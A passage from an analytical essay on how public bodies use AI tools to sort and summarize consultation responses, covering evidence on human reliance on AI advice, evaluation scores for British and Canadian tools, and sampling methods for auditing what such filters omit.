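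People's larger mistake was following the AI too little. When it was confident, they were right less often than if they had accepted its answer. The best policy let the AI decide those cases alone and gave people the uncertain ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of labor would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone, so on a task like this, little accuracy would now be lost if people stopped checking.

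Crowding out was stronger among professionals. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 resumes and gave a random subset of them algorithmic recommendations. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters were more likely to free-ride when the advice was too good, so a less accurate AI could lead to better joint decisions. This resembles the dip between partial and perfect advice. The experiment dates from 2022, however, and much better systems may since have passed the low point. The result also resembles the official who skips a standard test, if a recruiter mainly chooses between reading a resume properly and not reading it.

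### Readers who misjudge the advice

The theory assumes that the reader knows exactly how often the AI is wrong. If the reader doesn't know this, even the guarantee for two states fails. Suppose an AI labels road projects good or bad and is right 85 percent of the time, whether the project is good or bad. The official has the same prior of 0.3 and the same Shannon cost as before, so without any AI the official is right 90 percent of the time.

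| What the official believes about the AI | What the official does | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It is worthless | Reads about every project | 90 |
| It is right 85 percent of the time | Reads only about projects labeled good | 92 |
| It is right 96 percent of the time | Accepts every label unread | 85 |

An official who trusts the AI too much stops checking before the evidence justifies stopping. The AI's developers can prevent this without changing the AI by giving the official an accurate error rate that the official believes.

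Boyacı and colleagues extend their positive result to people who partly mistrust a reliable machine. However, their formula scores decisions by the probabilities those people believe, so it does not show how many decisions are actually right.

The experiments mostly found too little trust in AI. In the fact-checking study, people gave the AI's assessments about the right weight but were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. The second mistake matters for follow-up checks, because an official who confirms an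 AI's answer in documents the AI has already read will feel more certain than the evidence warrants.

Knowing the error rate may not be enough either. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85 percent accurate. In a treatment that triggered concern about their image, they followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often and substituted their own answers, which were right only about 25 percent of the time. The effort of paying attention does not explain that choice, because accepting the recommendation would have required none.

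## Checking a filter that officials rely on

An official can know how much to trust a filter only if someone has measured what it leaves out. Public bodies now use AI to sort and summarize more text than their staff have time to read, and a few have published such measurements.

### How governments use AI summaries

Much of the published evidence comes from public consultations, in which a government invites written comments on a proposal. Britain's Department for Transport runs about 55 a year. Its AI tool lists the themes in the answers to each question, staff correct the list, and the tool then labels every answer with the themes it contains. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. Highways Magazine quotes the department's estimate of roughly 15,000 hours saved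 to date. That figure assumes that staff would otherwise have analyzed every answer rigorously, but they sometimes analyze only a sample of a large consultation, so the real saving is probably smaller.

The Incubator for AI, a unit of the British government, has built a similar tool called Consult. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. In an earlier announcement, the government said that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response by hand. The unit is still testing it on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027 (Incubator for AI, *Processing consultation responses to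 support policymaking*).

Officials also use AI to help with their own reading. At its peak, a tool called Redbox helped 5,330 British officials summarize long documents and draft briefing notes. Commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot have since replaced it. *ChatCDC*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes a chatbot that summarizes research articles and meeting transcripts for staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The CDC also has a tool that sorts public comments on proposed rules by topic, but HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling* specifies that staff still read every comment afterward.

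### What the evaluations found

The British evaluations use the F1 score to compare the tools' labels with people's. Suppose a reviewer finds themes A and C in an answer and the tool finds only A. The tool has found half of the reviewer's themes (a *recall* of 0.5), and everything it found is right (a *precision* of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.67.

The Department for Transport's tool scored much higher when people saw its work first. It found 124 of the 165 themes, or 75 percent, that human analysts had identified independently. In live consultations, where reviewers started from the tool's list and corrected it, the original list contained 90 percent of the final themes. The tool's F1 score for labeling answers was 0.75 against independent analysts and 0.93 against reviewers who corrected its work. Some of the difference comes from different questions and later versions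 of the tool. But in a consultation on national transport strategy that appears in both tests, the tool found an average of 75 percent of the themes for the three questions people analyzed independently and 84 percent for the 19 they reviewed live. Reviewers who start from a list seem to overlook some of the themes missing from it.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) is larger but has this weakness throughout. Its 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits, and always saw Consult's labels first. They left the labels unchanged for 73 percent of the answers, whereas two reviewers of the same answer chose exactly the same labels only 65 percent of the time. The unit concludes that people agree with Consult more than with each other. But people who separately correct the same labels will usually end up closer to those labels than to each other.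 If two reviewers each left the labels unchanged for a random 73 percent of answers, both would leave them unchanged for only 53 percent of all answers.

The transport department has a fairer comparison, based on Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa, which measure agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. On eight questions, the tool agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, but most of those people were paid crowd workers. On a question that trained researchers had labeled independently, the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.77 and the tool's kappa with them was 0.60, though the sample was only 50 answers.

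The tools make different kinds of mistakes. Consult's reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so the tool tends to leave themes out. The transport department's tool, tested against independent analysts, had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.71, so it more often adds themes that the analysts did not see. An office therefore has to measure its own filter's error rate rather than rely on another's.

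A change in emphasis is harder to score than a missing label. In 2025, Canada's industry department (ISED) received 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI strategy and 32 expert reports. In *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), ISED explains that four language models identified the themes and human reviewers refined the results, and it calls the reporting "unbiased". In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared ISED's report with the expert reports and found that it turned disagreements about regulation into a consensus on trust, and urgent warnings about Canada's slowness into balanced lists of priorities.

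Geist also read the reports partly through AI summaries, and the official text leaves out less than the comparison suggests. For example, it includes calls for the government to become an early customer for Canadian AI and to fix slow procurement. We also can't tell from the comparison what the models smoothed over and what their human editors did.

BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports a check of the public's responses, which found words about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 percent. The official summary gave no such counts. BetaKit also suggests that the summary overstated productivity by listing it under the second heading, since only 21 percent of entries mentioned it. The placement is weak evidence of overstatement, because the summary's eight headings appear to match the eight topics the government had asked about.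 If the government had published the counts with the summary, readers could have checked whether the summary overstated productivity.

### Reading under load

Consult's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per answer, including any corrections. Answers reviewed in under five seconds averaged 14 words and 0.40 corrections, while those that took over a minute averaged 70 words and 0.72 corrections. The answers that took over a minute therefore had almost two-thirds fewer corrections per word. Long answers may contain more repetition, or reviewers may have checked them less thoroughly, but the review times alone are not enough to tell which.

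In *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload*, Dai and Liu (2026) tested whether more material improves decisions. They had 90 agents run by a language model choose university programs in China, where published admission cutoffs can be used to score each choice. Each agent first got advice from a simulated parent and teacher, and then read 20 real online items about applications. Only about 10 percent of that text was both relevant to the agent and used. An agent whose feed had ten more useful items used about one more of them. The feed did not improve the agents' choices, and their reported anxiety rose by 0.31 on a seven-point scale.

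These results come from simulated agents, and Dai and Liu present them as mechanisms to test on real people. A model's rating of its own anxiety may reflect how people write about stress. Dai and Liu ran the experiment only once and did not vary the length of the feed. The study is useful to an office mainly for its design, which scores the decision after each new batch of information, whereas the British evaluations scored only the labels.

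### Rank the decisions

An audit should start with a list of the decisions that rely on the filter. For each one, the office writes down how much harm a mistake would do, who would be harmed, and what happens if nobody reads the material. It can then choose which decisions deserve an official's full attention.

Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, argue against spreading attention evenly. In their model, an organization has n tasks, and the person in charge of each learns some local news. That person can respond to the news or stick to a plan made in advance. Responding causes trouble unless colleagues hear about it and adjust, which they do with probability r = 1 − exp(−λt), where t is the meeting time spent on that task. The best share of the news to respond to is

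α = ϕ / (ϕ + β(n − 1)(1 − r)),

where ϕ is the importance of responding and β the harm done when a colleague is out of step. More meeting time makes it worthwhile to respond more, and a more responsive task makes better use of meeting time. Attention therefore pays off most where an organization already gives a lot of it, until further time on the same task adds little.

The next table shows a new calculation for ten equally important tasks, with ϕ, β and λ all set to 1 and six hours of meetings. The organization's payoff rises in proportion to the last column.

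| Tasks that share the six hours | Response on each of them | Response on each other task | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.17 | none left | 1.68 |

In the model, concentrating on two tasks is best and an even split is worst. With 12 hours, the organization should concentrate on four tasks. For a filter, this suggests that officials should read submissions in full for a few top decisions and handle the rest by fixed rules, such as refusing any project above a certain cost, instead of skimming everything. This is an analogy, because the model concerns colleagues who must coordinate, not officials who read submissions.

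When tasks differ in importance, Dessein and colleagues find that attention goes to the most important ones, and that a task can lose all of its attention after a small fall in importance. An office should therefore re-rank its tasks by importance regularly. Ranking shows which decisions get attention only out of habit, but it cannot reveal a problem that the filter has kept off the list.

### Find out what the filter is for and who set it

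The office should next record the filter's instructions, its categories, its measure of success, and who can change each of them. In 2025, staff of the US government's cost-cutting department asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programs that officials wanted to eliminate. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) quotes a civil-rights lawyer's warning that officials could just as easily tell a model to ignore public comments that mention race or gender. The lawyer was not claiming that an agency had done this. Anyone who read the prompt would notice such an instruction, but someone who read only the summary might not.

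With Consult, the policy team running the consultation approves the list of themes and can add, edit or remove them. A team that wants a proposal to pass could remove an awkward theme, and the tool would then not assign that theme to any answer. People who submit material may also try to manipulate the filter, so the transport department is testing whether malicious answers can influence its models. In Canada, ISED reported a success rate of at least 90 percent in categorizing responses but, according to BetaKit, did not disclose its prompts or how it determined success.

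A filter can also do well on its stated aim but badly on an unstated one. One of Dai and Liu's simulated mentors had data only on an agent's exam rank and past admission results. After its advice, the admission rate rose from 90 to 99 percent, but the share of attainable choices that included a subject the agent liked fell from 79 to 59 percent.

An auditor can read the instructions to learn what the filter was meant to do, but a language model may not follow them. The transport department found that minor changes in a prompt altered its tool's results, so an audit has to examine the output as well.

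### Compare a random sample with the source

The auditor draws items at random from everything the office received, including items the filter left out. Before looking at the summary, the auditor reads each item and notes what the official needs to know, so that omissions in the summary don't affect the notes.

Suppose that in 5 percent of items, the filter leaves out an important fact against the road project. The chance that 60 randomly chosen items include at least one such omission is

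1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954.

| Items audited | Omission rate of 5% | Omission rate of 2% | Omission rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 45% | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | 70% | 45% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 91% | 70% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 95% |

If an auditor finds nothing in 60 items, the office can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5 percent, but not that it is below 1 percent. The table's figures also depend on the auditor recognizing every such omission. If the auditor notices only 60 percent of them, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 60 items, when the true rate is 5 percent, falls from 95 to 84 percent.

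Checking for several missing themes at once takes a larger sample. The transport department's calculator gives a recommended sample of 120 out of 5,000 answers for 95 percent confidence of seeing all 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5 percent of answers. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same number. The probability that a given theme is missing from n answers is 0.95ⁿ, and 15 times that probability falls below 0.05 at n = 112. With 60 answers, the chance of seeing all 15 themes is about 50 percent.

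A random sample usually reveals routine omissions but is likely to miss rare ones. If only one of 5,000 documents contains the ground survey that should stop the road, a sample of 60 has a 1.2 percent chance of including it. The office therefore needs a separate search for facts that could decide the matter alone. The transport department's tool lists rare themes separately for this reason, and the team on the water review read major stakeholders' submissions in full.

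The audit also does not cover people who never wrote in. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that short deadlines like Canada's favor those with time and resources.

### Give some officials the fuller file

To learn whether the omissions affect decisions, an office can give officials the full file instead of the brief in some randomly chosen cases. It should not give them both, since even accurate advice can stop a reader from checking.

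The comparison requires many decisions. If the brief raises the approval rate from 50 to 60 percent, the office needs about 390 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rate rises to 70 percent, it needs only 93 in each group. An office with few decisions could instead have several officials decide the same past cases, giving some officials the brief and others the file, though people may read a practice case differently from a real one.

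A difference between the groups shows that the filter affects decisions, but not that it makes them worse. In the maintenance-budget example, officials with the whole file made larger errors than those with a well-meaning adviser's selective report. The office therefore needs a better standard than the full-file group, such as the eventual outcome or the judgment of a panel with several days to read everything. The panel should judge individual projects, not just the overall approval rate, because a filter that causes ten wrong approvals and ten wrong rejections leaves the rate unchanged.

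Similar decisions in both groups don't prove that the brief is complete either, because busy officials may skim the full file and learn only what the brief would have told them.

### Track follow-up questions by stakes

A filter may work well at first and then make officials complacent. The office can watch for this by recording how often officials ask a question or open the annex, separately for important and routine files. If they used to open the annex for 40 percent of important files and 10 percent of routine ones, and the filter reduces both figures to 10 percent, they have stopped giving important files extra care. The office should compare these rates with its own rates from before the filter, because Dean and Neligh found that people respond less to stakes than the standard models predict.

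Officials may also ask fewer questions because the brief now answers them. An office can check by having someone investigate a random sample of important cases in which nobody asked a question. It should also keep the records from whoever controls the filter, because a biased adviser who knows how little an official will read can tell that official less.

### Check which way the omissions lean

Even a filter that serves its reader perfectly omits things. A well-meaning adviser may hide the size of a clear-cut benefit so that the official concentrates on close calls. Omissions matter when they favor one choice, but an audit of 60 items can seldom establish whether they do. At an omission rate of 5 percent, the audit finds about three omissions. Even if all three are facts against the road, a filter equally likely to drop facts on either side would produce that result one time in eight.

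If 80 percent of a filter's omissions favor approval, the auditor needs to find about 20 omissions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from an even split. At a rate of one omission per 20 items, that means auditing about 400 items.

An even split is the right standard only if the source material is balanced too. In the following invented example, two filters each leave out 40 of the 200 distinct points in a sample.

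| | Points against the road | Points for the road |
|---|---|---|
| In the source material | 140 | 60 |
| Omitted by filter A | 28 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| Omitted by filter B | 36 (26%) | 4 (7%) |

Most of the points filter A omits are against the road, but only because most of the material is against it. Filter B drops points against the road almost four times as often as points for it, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 500 samples. The auditor should count distinct points rather than documents, because a filter that merges a thousand copies of a campaign letter loses little information except the number of senders. The auditor should also record how important each point is, since one missing ground survey may matter more than all the other omissions together.

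The Incubator for AI ran a similar test across groups of people. Its reviewers marked an answer "none of the above" if it raised a topic missing from the list of themes. They did so for 4.41 percent of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39 percent from people who did not, so the list covered both groups' answers about equally well. The same comparison between supporters and opponents of a proposal would test for political slant. Reading the unmatched answers would also show whether they are scattered harmlessly over many topics or concentrated on one that is nearly a major theme.

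A filter can lean clearly to one side and still serve its reader, as the well-meaning adviser's two-message budget brief did when it hid more on one side than on the other. The auditor should therefore consider the lean together with the comparison of decisions. If officials who read the brief approve projects that the panel would reject, and the omissions favor approval, the filter is probably serving someone else. This is more likely still if the brief grades only the rejected projects, as upper censorship does.
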